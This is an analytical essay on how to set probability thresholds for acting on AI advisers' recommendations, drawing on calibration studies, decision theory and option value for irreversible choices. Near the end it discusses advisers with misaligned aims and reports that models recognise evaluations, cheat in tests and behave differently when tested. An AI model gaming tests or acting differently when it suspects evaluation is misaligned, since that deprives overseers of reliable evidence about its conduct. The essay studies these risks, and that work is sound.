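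For the patient with a published benefit-to-harm ratio of 3, the physicians' ratings gave ratios from 0.75 to 49.5, which correspond to thresholds from 57% down to 2%. Nearly all the physicians treated that patient, because the 50% probability was above most of their thresholds. A probability of 24% would have been above only about half the thresholds.

A doctor's regret may reflect real harms that death rates leave out, so it is worth taking seriously. But the patient is the one who bears the loss. An adviser trained to imitate doctors' decisions would learn the influence of their regret along with their expertise.

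### Whose losses set the threshold

Suppose a scan shows a growth on a singer's vocal cords, and an adviser puts the probability of cancer at 50%. An operation would remove the growth but permanently damage the voice. The singer and the hospital rate the possible outcomes from 0 to 100 (the figures are invented):

| Outcome | Singer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer, no operation | 100 | 100 |
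| Operation, with or without cancer | 60 | 90 |
| Cancer, no operation | 40 | 40 |

For the singer, operating gains 20 points if there is cancer and loses 40 if there is not, so the threshold is 40/60, or 67%. The hospital regards a damaged voice as a minor complication, so it sees a gain of 50 and a loss of 10, which puts its threshold at 10/60, or 17%. At a 50% chance of cancer, the operation gains an average of 20 points by the hospital's ratings and loses an average of 10 by the singer's. They agree about the evidence and about how bad an untreated cancer would be. If the adviser applies the hospital's threshold and shows only "operate", the singer may never find out that the disagreement was about the value of a voice.

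Developers, rather than patients or hospitals, often pick the threshold. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) describes a classifier for public defibrillators that detects whether a heart needs a shock. Its developers replaced the default cut-off of 0.5 with 0.70 for every user, because the American Heart Association's criteria set different requirements for sensitivity and specificity. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, this cut-off would imply a loss ratio of 2.3 for anyone who collapsed near the device. A default is unavoidable here because an unconscious person cannot state a preference. Cancer-screening patients can say beforehand how they feel about false alarms and missed tumours, so a vendor of screening software cannot justify a default in the same way.

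The people who choose a cut-off may also have losses of their own. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) models an institution that is liable for its classifier's errors, and finds that the best cut-off shifts with the institution's aversion to risk. The cut-off for a treatment could therefore change even when nothing has changed for the patient. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025), health insurers already use AI to automate decisions about authorising care, and patients and clinicians have sued, arguing that opaque algorithms deny care unjustly. An insurer that wrongly approves a treatment pays for it, while a wrong refusal mostly harms the patient.

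The ratio is harder to find in language models because they have no explicit cut-off. To show that users can steer one model towards different values, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a short 14-year-old boy who might receive growth hormone and told it to act as his doctor, his insurer or his parents. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) have developed an audit for inferring a model's priorities from its decisions on ethical dilemmas that clinicians have verified. Kohane (2025), in *The Human Values Project*, calls for an international effort to collect data on how people make such decisions, starting with triage.

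Letting each patient set the threshold works when the patient bears nearly all the consequences, but not for isolating someone who may be infectious or allocating donated kidneys. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) considers a system that either offers a kidney in the usual order or routes it out of sequence. Across the cost ratios it examines, the probability needed to keep to the usual order ranges from 10% to 91%. People on the waiting list have opposing interests in the choice of ratio, so a public body should set it and publish it. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical AI, meets part of this need by requiring the person responsible for a care pathway to document and justify each cut-off, and to set tighter ones for irreversible actions. Clinicians who did not design the pathway review cases near the cut-off, but none of the framework's six steps for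 setting a cut-off involves a patient.

European law may require more of these choices to be made openly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) argues that the AI Act's accuracy requirement depends on deciding what level is acceptable and whether a system must reach it for every relevant group in the population. Testing alone cannot settle either question.

### Losses that may not be traded

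Some people object to measuring certain losses at all. They argue that an innocent person has a right not to be killed, and that benefits to other people, however large, do not weigh against that right. In their view, giving the death a value L to compare with a gain G already treats the person's life as something that can be traded for a large enough gain.

Defenders of the formula reply that any rule that sometimes permits action implies a ratio. A court that convicts at 95% certainty behaves as if a wrongful conviction were 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, whether or not its judges would say so. Even the standards of certainty for killing in war require less than proof. On this view, refusing to name a ratio protects no one and makes the ratio harder to criticise.

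The reply is correct about any single decision, but it does not show that people who believe in rights are trading one loss against another. Suppose L is 19 and G is 1, so the threshold is 95%. If the gain from acting rises to 10, the formula lowers the threshold to 19/29, or about 66%. Someone who believes in a right not to be punished while innocent can insist on 95% in both cases, because they think a person is owed that much evidence before others may harm them. An observer could still fit the formula to both decisions, but only by raising L tenfold along with G, and L would then no longer measure how bad the punishment is.

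Anyone who holds that view has to explain why 95% is enough when 90% is not, and the view can permit very large losses to people whom action would have saved. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) raises the problem for decisions about detaining defendants. Wrongly releasing someone puts other people at risk, and how to weigh those people's claims against the defendant's remains a substantive question. The article also notes that many uses of machine learning involve no potential violation of rights. The formula needs no special defence in those cases. Where an action would kill or imprison someone, a reasonable compromise is to set a minimum standard of evidence that no gain can lower, and to use the formula only to decide whether to demand more.

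### Choices whose value nobody can know beforehand

The singer rated life with a damaged voice at 60 without having lived it. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose 2014 work Ji summarises, calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it may change what the person values. Losing a voice could be both. Suppose that a year after the operation the singer is teaching and rates this life at 85. By that rating, operating gains 45 points if there is cancer and loses 15 if there is not, so the threshold for operating falls from 67% to 25%. If the chance of cancer is 50%, the singer should refuse the operation under the earlier rating but have it under the later one. More medical data would not settle which rating should count.

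Ji argues that AI advice hides this problem. A probability or a ranking can make a future look more settled than it is, so a person treats the choice as being between known options with uncertain odds. A confidence interval does not help, because it describes uncertainty about what will happen, not about how much the outcome will be worth. Ji therefore wants advisers to state which values they assume and what they cannot know.

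One answer is to ask others who have had the same operation and average their reports. This is far better than guessing, but the experience has changed those people too, and their ratings may reflect the change. Ji's claim that advice misleads people in this way is a philosophical argument, not an experimental result, and doctors' predictions could mislead people just as easily. Still, the claim gives a further reason to prefer an adviser that reports the probability of cancer to one that says which life would be better. Ji also proposes that institutions record the assumptions behind their recommendations and help people return to paths that bad advice closed off. That could help a student whom an adviser steered into the wrong degree, but it would not restore the singer's voice.

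## What an AI adviser's record says about its next recommendation

A singer whose threshold for surgery is 67% needs to know whether the adviser's recommendation to operate is more than 67% likely to be right. To work this out, the singer needs the base rate and some reason to think the adviser's past cases resemble this one, as well as the adviser's accuracy.

### From accuracy to predictive value

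Suppose 10% of cases warrant action, and an adviser's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Its developers could truthfully call it 90% accurate. In 1,000 cases, 100 warrant action, and the adviser flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 900, which is another 90. It therefore recommends action 180 times, and half of those recommendations are wrong.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

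predictive value = sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)).

Here that is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. The rule is simpler in odds. After the adviser recommends action, the odds that action is warranted equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, s/(1 − c). This is how often the adviser recommends action when action is warranted, divided by how often it does so when action is not warranted. In the example, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the odds beforehand were 1 to 9, so the recommendation makes the odds even.

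Acting is worthwhile when the odds exceed L/G, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed L/G × (1 − b)/b. For a loss ratio of 19 (a threshold of 95%), the adviser in the example needs a likelihood ratio of 19 × 9 = 171. If its sensitivity stays at 90%, its false positive rate has to fall from 10% to about 0.5%. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because an adviser that caught all 100 warranted cases but still wrongly flagged 90 others would be right in only 53% of the cases it flagged.

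| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for a 95% threshold | Highest false positive rate at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 4.7% |
| 10% | 171 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1,881 | 0.05% |

The invented adviser for comatose patients had the same 90% specificity and a predictive value of 92%. Its predictive value was that high because 67% of those patients would have had a poor outcome anyway. On a ward where only 10% would, its predictive value would be 40%. A hospital therefore needs to know the base rate among its own patients, and it must judge which group to use, because a patient belongs to many groups with different base rates. A sensible choice is the narrowest group with enough past cases to measure both the base rate and the adviser's errors.

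Predictive value is also an average over all of an adviser's recommendations, whereas the threshold applies to each one. Suppose that, of the 435 recommendations to withdraw life support, 300 were clear cases in which the adviser was right 98% of the time, and 135 were doubtful cases in which it was right 80% of the time. With a loss ratio of 10, following only the clear recommendations gains 294 − 6 × 10 = 234 units, while following all of them gains 72. With a loss ratio of 20, following only the clear ones still gains 174 units, but following all of them loses 258. An adviser that reports a probability for each case can therefore be worth using even when the same recommendations without probabilities would not be.

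### Comparing an adviser with a human expert

Suppose an AI adviser and a human expert both judge the same 1,000 cases, 100 of which warrant action.

| | AI adviser | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted cases flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Warranted cases missed | 5 | 30 |
| Other cases wrongly flagged | 18 | 9 |
| Total errors | 23 | 39 |
| Predictive value | 84% | 89% |

The AI makes far fewer errors than the human. Following the AI is worth 95G − 18L, and following the human is worth 70G − 9L, where G is the gain from a warranted action and L is the loss from a wrong one. The AI gets 25 more warranted cases right but also takes 9 more wrong actions, so following it is better only if L is less than about 2.8 (25/9) times G. If L is five times G, for example, following the AI is worth 5G and following the human is worth 25G.

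The human can be better than the AI and still not good enough to follow. Following the AI is worse than never acting once the ratio passes 5.3, and the same is true of following the human once it passes 7.8. At a ratio of 19, nobody should act on either one's recommendation without further evidence.

The comparison may be unfair to the AI, because its errors depend on its cut-off for flagging a case. With a stricter cut-off, it might flag 80 of the warranted cases and wrongly flag only 4 others, which would beat the human at every loss ratio. In that case, the AI can tell the cases apart well enough, but its cut-off was set for the wrong loss ratio. A buyer should ask how many warranted cases the AI catches when it makes no more false positives than the human experts.

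### Showing that rare errors are rare

Showing with 95% confidence that an adviser's false positive rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 cases without an error. These must all be cases in which acting would be wrong, because only those can produce a false positive. If the adviser's true error rate in such cases is e, the chance that it gets n of them right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of e at which that chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n. If acting is right in 10% of all cases, an institution would have to examine about 667 cases to find 600 in which it is wrong.

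A single error raises the number of cases required from 600 to about 950. Good advisers will often fail a test that allows no errors in 600 cases. An adviser with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the 0.5% limit, has a 45% chance of making at least one. If a developer repeats the test until the adviser passes, that pass is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, so every attempt has to be counted.

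This standard is stricter than the action threshold requires, because the threshold depends on the expected error rate and the standard uses a deliberately pessimistic upper bound. If someone starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, their expected rate after n error-free cases is 1/(n + 2), which falls to 0.5% after 198 cases. That starting assumption is arbitrary, and others give different answers. An institution that plans to take thousands of irreversible actions on the adviser's word may reasonably want the stricter standard, since an unexpectedly high error rate would affect all of them.

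For some decisions, both the required false positive rate and the number of cases needed to prove it are unattainable. If only 1% of cases warrant action, the false positive rate has to be about 0.05%, and proving that takes about 6,000 cases in which action was unwarranted and the adviser never recommended it. Someone also has to learn how each case turned out, and refusing a loan or withdrawing a ventilator can make that impossible.

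*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audits models that attach a confidence to each decision. Of 728 answers given in Portuguese with 100% confidence, 724 (99.45%) were right, with a 95% interval from 98.60% to 99.85%. This is enough to clear a 95% threshold on similar questions. But the interval extends below 99%, so even after hundreds of cases it is unclear whether a user with a 99% threshold should act.

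### Using stated confidence as the probability

Language models will state a confidence for any individual case, but using that figure as p can overstate the chance that the model is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. A probability of 88% justifies acting at loss ratios up to 7.3, but 79% justifies it only up to 3.8.

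The average doesn't show that the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. This pattern appeared in one of the six tests, in which a model received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at death, and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. Life tables supplied the true probability. On average, the models gave a 34.2% chance of being within one year, but the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better. The correlation between their confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others.

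Michael and colleagues also found that the non-reasoning models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers on this test, and the reasoning models in 61%. Rounding does little harm near 50% but matters near 100%. If a model gives no values between 95% and 100%, its answers cannot show whether a recommendation justifies a loss ratio of 19 or 99.

The best models can match a person at answering questions and judging how likely their answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and one human volunteer. It scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview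 scored 0.103 and the volunteer 0.105, but five models did worse than random guessing. One of the newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The paper concludes that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration, since the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The five poor scores are better evidence for this than the top of the ranking, where the two leading models are tied to three decimal places. The Brier score also reflects both accuracy and calibration, rather than calibration alone.

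Overconfidence has persisted in more recent comparisons. *GLiDE* (2026) reports that nine models were overconfident by 2.5 to 10.5 percentage points, and the paper's own model, also called GLiDE, by 1.1. When GLiDE's confidence was above 90%, it was right 97.4% of the time, which would support a loss ratio of up to 37. But its average calibration error was 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on knowledge questions, so a user who relied on the overall figure could badly misjudge its reliability in a particular field.

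Legal questions produced worse results. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 6.7% of all cases, Perplexity AI in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. The error rate among confident answers alone was at least as high, because these percentages also count cases in which the system was less sure. Meta AI's confident answers were therefore right at most 68% of the time, which is too low to justify delegating a decision with a loss ratio above about 2.2.

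Even a well-calibrated model may not act on its own confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline questions in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost the number of points set in the prompt, and declining scored 0. The penalty is thus the loss ratio, and a model should answer only if its confidence reaches the action threshold. The models answered almost every question at penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100, and telling them to use their confidence in deciding made little difference. A user who puts the loss ratio in the prompt therefore cannot assume that the model will apply it.

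Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding answers whose stated confidence was too low. On a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more, the ten models' normalised scores rose from between −0.86 and −0.52 to between −0.46 and just below zero. Despite this large improvement, every score stayed negative because an outside threshold cannot correct confidence figures that are badly wrong, so the models would have done better to answer none of those questions.

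Stated confidence ranks cases reasonably well. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one between 80% and 96% of the time. To turn the ranking into a probability, an institution can look up how often past recommendations at the same stated confidence were right and use that figure as p. If recommendations stated at 95% were right 88% of the time, p is 88%. The audit tried a similar correction that rescaled all of a model's confidence figures together. For one model in English, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 23 percentage points to 2, but the gap was still 18 points in the worst subject area, although small samples exaggerate such gaps. The institution therefore has to base the correction on past cases of the same kind as the decision. Fifty past cases at the relevant confidence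 level are too few to support a threshold of 99%.

An AI adviser's confidence in a recommendation can also depend on how the user asks. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own rather than the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. An easy precaution is to ask again in a new conversation and present the recommendation as someone else's.

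### When a record does not transfer

Even a long and accurate record may not predict how well an adviser will handle the decisions with the most at stake, because these are often unlike past cases. Suppose an adviser errs in 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. If nine-tenths of the test cases are easy, it will be right in about 97% of them. But if people then settle the easy cases themselves and consult it only about the hard ones, it will be right 80% of the time.

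Differences of that size occur in practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested flagship models from six companies on questions about a folder of financial documents. The models were right 83% to 89% of the time when the folder held only relevant documents, but 68% to 81% when it also held irrelevant ones, as a real folder would. They correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups in the clean folder, but only 38% to 71% of questions that needed five in the full folder. The five-look-up figures are rough, because there were only seven such questions, each asked three times, and an audit found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how the program graded answers. Still, a buyer who had seen only short questions and tidy folders would have greatly overestimated all six models.

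A record can also mislead when many institutions rely on the same model. Suppose each of a hundred hospitals meets one patient with the same rare pattern on a scan. If a hundred doctors each have an independent 1% chance of misreading it, there will be one error on average, and hardly ever more than four. If all the hospitals use one model, and there is a 1% chance that it misreads this pattern, the average is still one error, but either all the hospitals make the error or none do. The expected loss is the same in both cases if losses simply add up, but often they don't. If a hundred banks wrongly sell the same bond on the same day, the price can collapse, making each bank's L larger than if it had sold alone.

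One advantage of a shared error is that developers can correct it everywhere once somebody finds it. The correction helps future patients, but not those who have already had an irreversible treatment.

Correlated errors weaken the evidence too. If 600 test cases consist of 60 batches of ten near-identical ones, and the adviser gets each batch entirely right or entirely wrong, the test provides only as much evidence as 60 independent cases, and the upper bound on the error rate is 5% instead of 0.5%. Correlated errors also make a second opinion less informative. In the example with a 10% base rate, one recommendation to act is 50% likely to be right. If a second adviser with the same error rates agrees, and its errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 81 and the probability rises to 90%. If the second adviser is a copy of the same model and makes the same mistakes, the probability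 stays at 50%.

Another problem arises when an adviser recommends whichever of several options has the highest estimate. Suppose ten treatments each have a 70% chance of success, and the adviser's estimate for each is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%. The estimates are right on average, but there is a 98% chance that at least one treatment gets an estimate of 80%, and the adviser will then recommend a treatment with that estimate. A doctor who requires a 75% chance of success will nearly always act, although none of the treatments meets that threshold.

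Choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The effect grows with the number of options and the uncertainty of the estimates, and it is strongest for drastic and novel actions because there is little data about them. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to move each estimate towards what one would have expected of such an option beforehand, with the least certain estimates moving the most. If a doctor knows that ten treatments come from a group with a 70% success rate, and the highest estimate among them is 80%, she would lower that estimate almost to 70%. An institution can check for the curse by measuring calibration on the options the adviser recommended, rather than on every option it scored.

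### Advisers whose aims differ from the user's

An adviser may be wrong about the facts, or it may recommend an action to serve some other aim, such as its vendor's revenue or a goal it acquired by accident in training. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it is rational to delegate to such an adviser. The answer depends on how accurate the adviser's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its *reach*, meaning the decisions and options available to it.

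Hardly any adviser, human or artificial, could meet the standard required for a principal to be willing to delegate every decision to it. If the two share the same values, she must trust its beliefs totally, meaning that whenever she learns that the adviser expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect it to be at least t as well. If their values may differ, a further theorem shows that, for every pair of actions, the adviser must prefer the one she would prefer once she knew what it believes and values.

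Restricting the decisions makes delegation much easier to justify. Suppose the principal thinks that rain is 50% likely. The agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%, and she thinks it is so underconfident that 60% means rain is certain and 40% means there will be none. Somebody will offer her a ticket that pays 1 unit if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. If the price is 0.5, she would break even on average by deciding alone. The agent would buy only when rain was coming, so she would gain 0.25 on average by delegating. If the price is 0.9, the agent would not buy even when rain was coming, but she would not buy on her own either. She never does worse on average by delegating, although she would disagree with some of the agent's choices.

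People usually choose an adviser before they know which problems it will face, so in Herrmann and colleagues' analysis the principal averages over the problems she expects. Rare problems can dominate that average. Suppose delegating a routine decision gains 1 unit compared with deciding alone, but delegating loses 200 units in the rare situations where the adviser's aims conflict with the principal's. Delegating is then better on average only if fewer than 1 in 201 decisions, or about 0.5%, involve such a conflict. Showing this from experience would again take about 600 decisions in real use without a conflict. If the principal can recognise the dangerous situations in advance, she can keep those decisions for herself and delegate the rest.

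Reach affects which problems a decision-maker faces, as well as how it answers them. In one of the paper's examples, the principal and the agent have the same beliefs and values, and each faces a box chosen at random from those within reach. Opening a box gives one of its payoffs, each equally likely, and leaving it closed gives zero. Both open a box unless its average payoff is negative.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Opened? | Within reach of |
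|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Yes | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Yes | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Yes | Agent only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Yes | Agent only |

The principal averages (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.67 units per box, when she decides alone. The agent averages (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5, or 1.9, so she can benefit from delegating even if the agent is somewhat misaligned. An agent that kept 1 unit from every decision for itself would still leave her with 0.9, more than she could get alone. People accept similar terms from a financial adviser who charges fees they would rather not pay.

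Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a score that subtracts gains from losses, so lower is better. The principal scores −0.11 and the agent −1.57. But the score counts each gain twice, as a loss if the agent misses it and as a gain if the agent takes it. Elkan warned lenders about this double counting, which would lower a threshold of 95% to about 90%. Plain average payoffs avoid the problem and support the paper's main point just as well.

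The boxes that only the agent can reach are all harmless, which makes delegation look better than it otherwise would. If there were a sixth box that a perfectly aligned agent would leave shut but a slightly misaligned one would open, with an average loss of 100 units, the average would fall from 1.9 to about −15. The paper acknowledges that reach can make things much worse. An agent with access to a company's bank accounts or live systems can do useful things that its user cannot, but it can also cause losses that the user alone could not. Cutting off access to the few actions with the largest losses may therefore do more good than modestly improving the agent's values.

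Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but they accept that this works less well as the stakes rise. Tests are the obvious substitute, but a clean test record is weak evidence of how a model will behave in use if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

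A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, worse or no differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that describes its results as very tentative, reports that another Anthropic model cheated in 34% of runs of one test, but in only 7% when the prompt also stated that the test measured agents' behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that six models all did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its score, depending on whether the description was correct.

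Test results can therefore make an adviser look either safer or more dangerous than it is. If wrong actions are irreversible and do much more harm than right ones do good, overestimating the adviser's safety is the worse error. An institution can use tests to reject advisers that fail badly, but the 600 clean cases should come from real use, during which the institution compares the adviser's recommendations with what happened but does not yet act on them.

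## Why irreversible choices need a higher probability

An institution that compares an adviser's recommendations with what happens, without yet acting on them, is waiting for information. Waiting can be worthwhile for a single decision too. The action threshold L/(L+G) omits this option because it is based on a choice between acting now and never acting. If someone could act tomorrow instead, and would know more by then, acting today also has to be better than waiting.

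### Acting now or waiting for the truth

Suppose that acting gains 10 units if the recommendation is right (G) and loses 50 if it is wrong (L), so the ordinary threshold is 50/60, or 83%. The truth will come out tomorrow, and acting then would still bring a share d of the gain. Someone who waits will act only if the recommendation turns out to be right. They gain dG with probability p and otherwise lose nothing, so waiting is worth pdG. Acting now is better when

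pG − (1 − p)L > pdG.

Subtracting pdG from both sides and adding (1 − p)L gives p(1 − d)G > (1 − p)L, and solving for p gives

p > L/(L + (1 − d)G).

This is the ordinary threshold with (1 − d)G in place of G. A person who acts today instead of tomorrow gains only the part of G that the delay would have destroyed, but still risks all of L. If d is 0.9, that part is 1 unit. The loss ratio then rises from 5 to 50, and the threshold rises to 50/51, or 98%. If d is 0.3, the part is 7 units and the threshold is 50/57, or 88%. If the delay would destroy the whole gain, the threshold is 83% again.

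At a probability of 90%, acting now gains 9 − 5 = 4 units on average. This is better than never acting, but waiting is worth 8.1 units if d is 0.9.

Waiting sometimes has a cost that doesn't depend on the truth, such as a fee to keep an offer open. A fee of c lowers the threshold for acting now to (L − c)/(L + (1 − d)G). With a fee of 2 units and a d of 0.9, that is 48/51, or 94%. Waiting is then worth 9p − 2, so the fee also makes waiting worse than declining when p is below 22%. It is therefore best to decline at once below 22%, wait between 22% and 94%, and act above 94%.

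### Recovering part of the loss

The model so far assumes that a wrong action loses all 50 units for good. Suppose instead that someone who acts wrongly today finds out tomorrow and recovers a share r of the loss. Only (1 − r)L is then at risk, and the threshold becomes (1 − r)L/((1 − r)L + (1 − d)G). With a d of 0.9, it falls slowly at first:

| Share of the loss recovered | Probability needed to act now |
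|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 98% | 50% |

Promising people an appeal or compensation does little to justify acting early unless the remedy would restore nearly everything they lost. If a wrong action can be undone without any loss, there is no reason to wait. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* likewise argues that uncertainty does not affect when a firm should make an investment it can fully reverse.

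Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition*, study a choice that people can reverse for a fee. One of their motivations is companies' adoption of new AI tools. A buyer chooses between a familiar product and a new one of unknown quality, pays to learn about the new one beforehand, and may exchange it later. The right to exchange it makes the buyer investigate less before choosing. A low fee leads the buyer to choose sooner, while a high fee makes the buyer more likely to pick the familiar product.

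Recovery also depends on somebody noticing the mistake. A company soon learns that a new tool doesn't work, but a hospital rarely learns that it was wrong to withdraw life support. If an action destroys the evidence that it was wrong, r is zero, even for a repairable loss.

### Learning part of the truth

Waiting usually brings more evidence but seldom settles the question. Suppose it brings a signal with sensitivity s and specificity c, and the person who waits acts only if the signal favours acting. Waiting is then worth psdG − (1 − p)(1 − c)L, because the signal will sometimes be unfavourable when acting is right and favourable when it is wrong. Acting now is better than waiting when p exceeds cL/(cL + (1 − sd)G). If this threshold is below the ordinary one, the ordinary threshold applies, because acting must also be better than never acting.

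| What waiting reveals | Threshold if d is 0.9 | Threshold if d is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 98% | 88% |
| A signal that is right 90% of the time | 96% | 86% |
| A signal that is right 60% of the time | 87% | 83% |
| Nothing | 83% | 83% |

A good but imperfect signal justifies nearly as much patience as the truth would. A poor signal justifies a little if the delay is cheap and none if it is expensive. (A decision-maker can sometimes pay for a test instead of waiting for evidence to arrive.)

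### Wild land and factories

Economists worked out this reasoning by asking when to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher made the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar one that year. Fisher and Hanemann set out the model in simpler notation in *Option Value* (1989). A planner either develops a tract of land now or preserves it and decides again later. Development is permanent, and the later benefits of each use are uncertain. The planner has more reason to preserve the land now if better information will arrive before the second decision.

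The proof compares an average of maximums with a maximum of averages. Suppose that preserved land will be worth either 0 or 10 in the second period, with equal probability, and that developed land will be worth 6. A planner who learns nothing before choosing will develop the land, because 6 is more than the average of 5 from preserving it. A planner who learns the preserved land's value first will develop if it is 0 and preserve if it is 10, which gives an average of 8. Learning can never lower the planner's average, because the planner can always ignore the information. The argument does not require risk aversion.

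Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the idea with a perennial wild relative of corn that resists several major viruses. Researchers found it in a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico, in a habitat that development could have destroyed. In the example, which mixes real and invented figures, the expected future benefits are $3.1 billion from developing the land and less than $0.8 billion from preserving it. Preservation has only a 25% chance of bringing any benefit. Even so, being able to learn more before deciding is worth $328 million, so the planner should develop the land now only if the immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that.

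Pindyck (1990) applied similar reasoning to firms in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, and later expanded it into a book with Avinash Dixit, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In his main example, a firm can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of $300 in present value. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, raises that to $386. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now has a positive expected profit.

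Pindyck calculates that the firm should wait unless the probability of a price rise is above 88%. If it had to build now or never, his figures imply a threshold of only 20%, or 200/1,000, because building now gains $800 if the price rises and loses $200 if it falls. A firm that can wait still gets $773 if the price rises and avoids the loss if it falls. Because a year's delay costs the firm only $27 when the price rises, the threshold increases to 200/227, or 88%.

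Investing now "kills" the option to invest later, as Pindyck puts it, so the cost of investing includes the value of that option. The option is worth more when the future is less certain. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. Oil prices had fallen, but uncertainty about them had grown, which made the right to drill later more valuable and drilling immediately less attractive.

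### Two measures of the value of waiting

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two quantities that economists call "option value". Quasi-option value, used by Arrow and Fisher's followers, is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. The option value used by Dixit and Pindyck's followers is the net gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with the best choice for someone who must either act now or never act.

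The example with a G of 10, an L of 50 and a d of 0.9 shows why the difference matters:

| | p = 95% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 7.00 | 9.40 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 6.05 | 8.41 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 8.55 | 8.91 |
| Quasi-option value | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Dixit and Pindyck's value | 1.55 | 0 |

At 95%, waiting is better, even though acting now is worth 7 units and the quasi-option value is only 2.5. A person who waits can still act tomorrow, which is worth 6.05 units even if they learn nothing. Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that the gain from acting now has to exceed the sum of both amounts, which is 8.55 here. At 99%, acting now is better, yet the quasi-option value is still positive, because learning would improve the decision of someone who waited, though not by enough to justify waiting. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is simpler to use,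 because a positive value always means that waiting is best.

Neither measure should be added to a calculation that already allows for waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, quotes Freeman and colleagues as saying that someone who already knows the best sequence of decisions has no reason to calculate quasi-option value separately. A hospital that raised L to reflect the lost option and also used the threshold for waiting would count the option twice.

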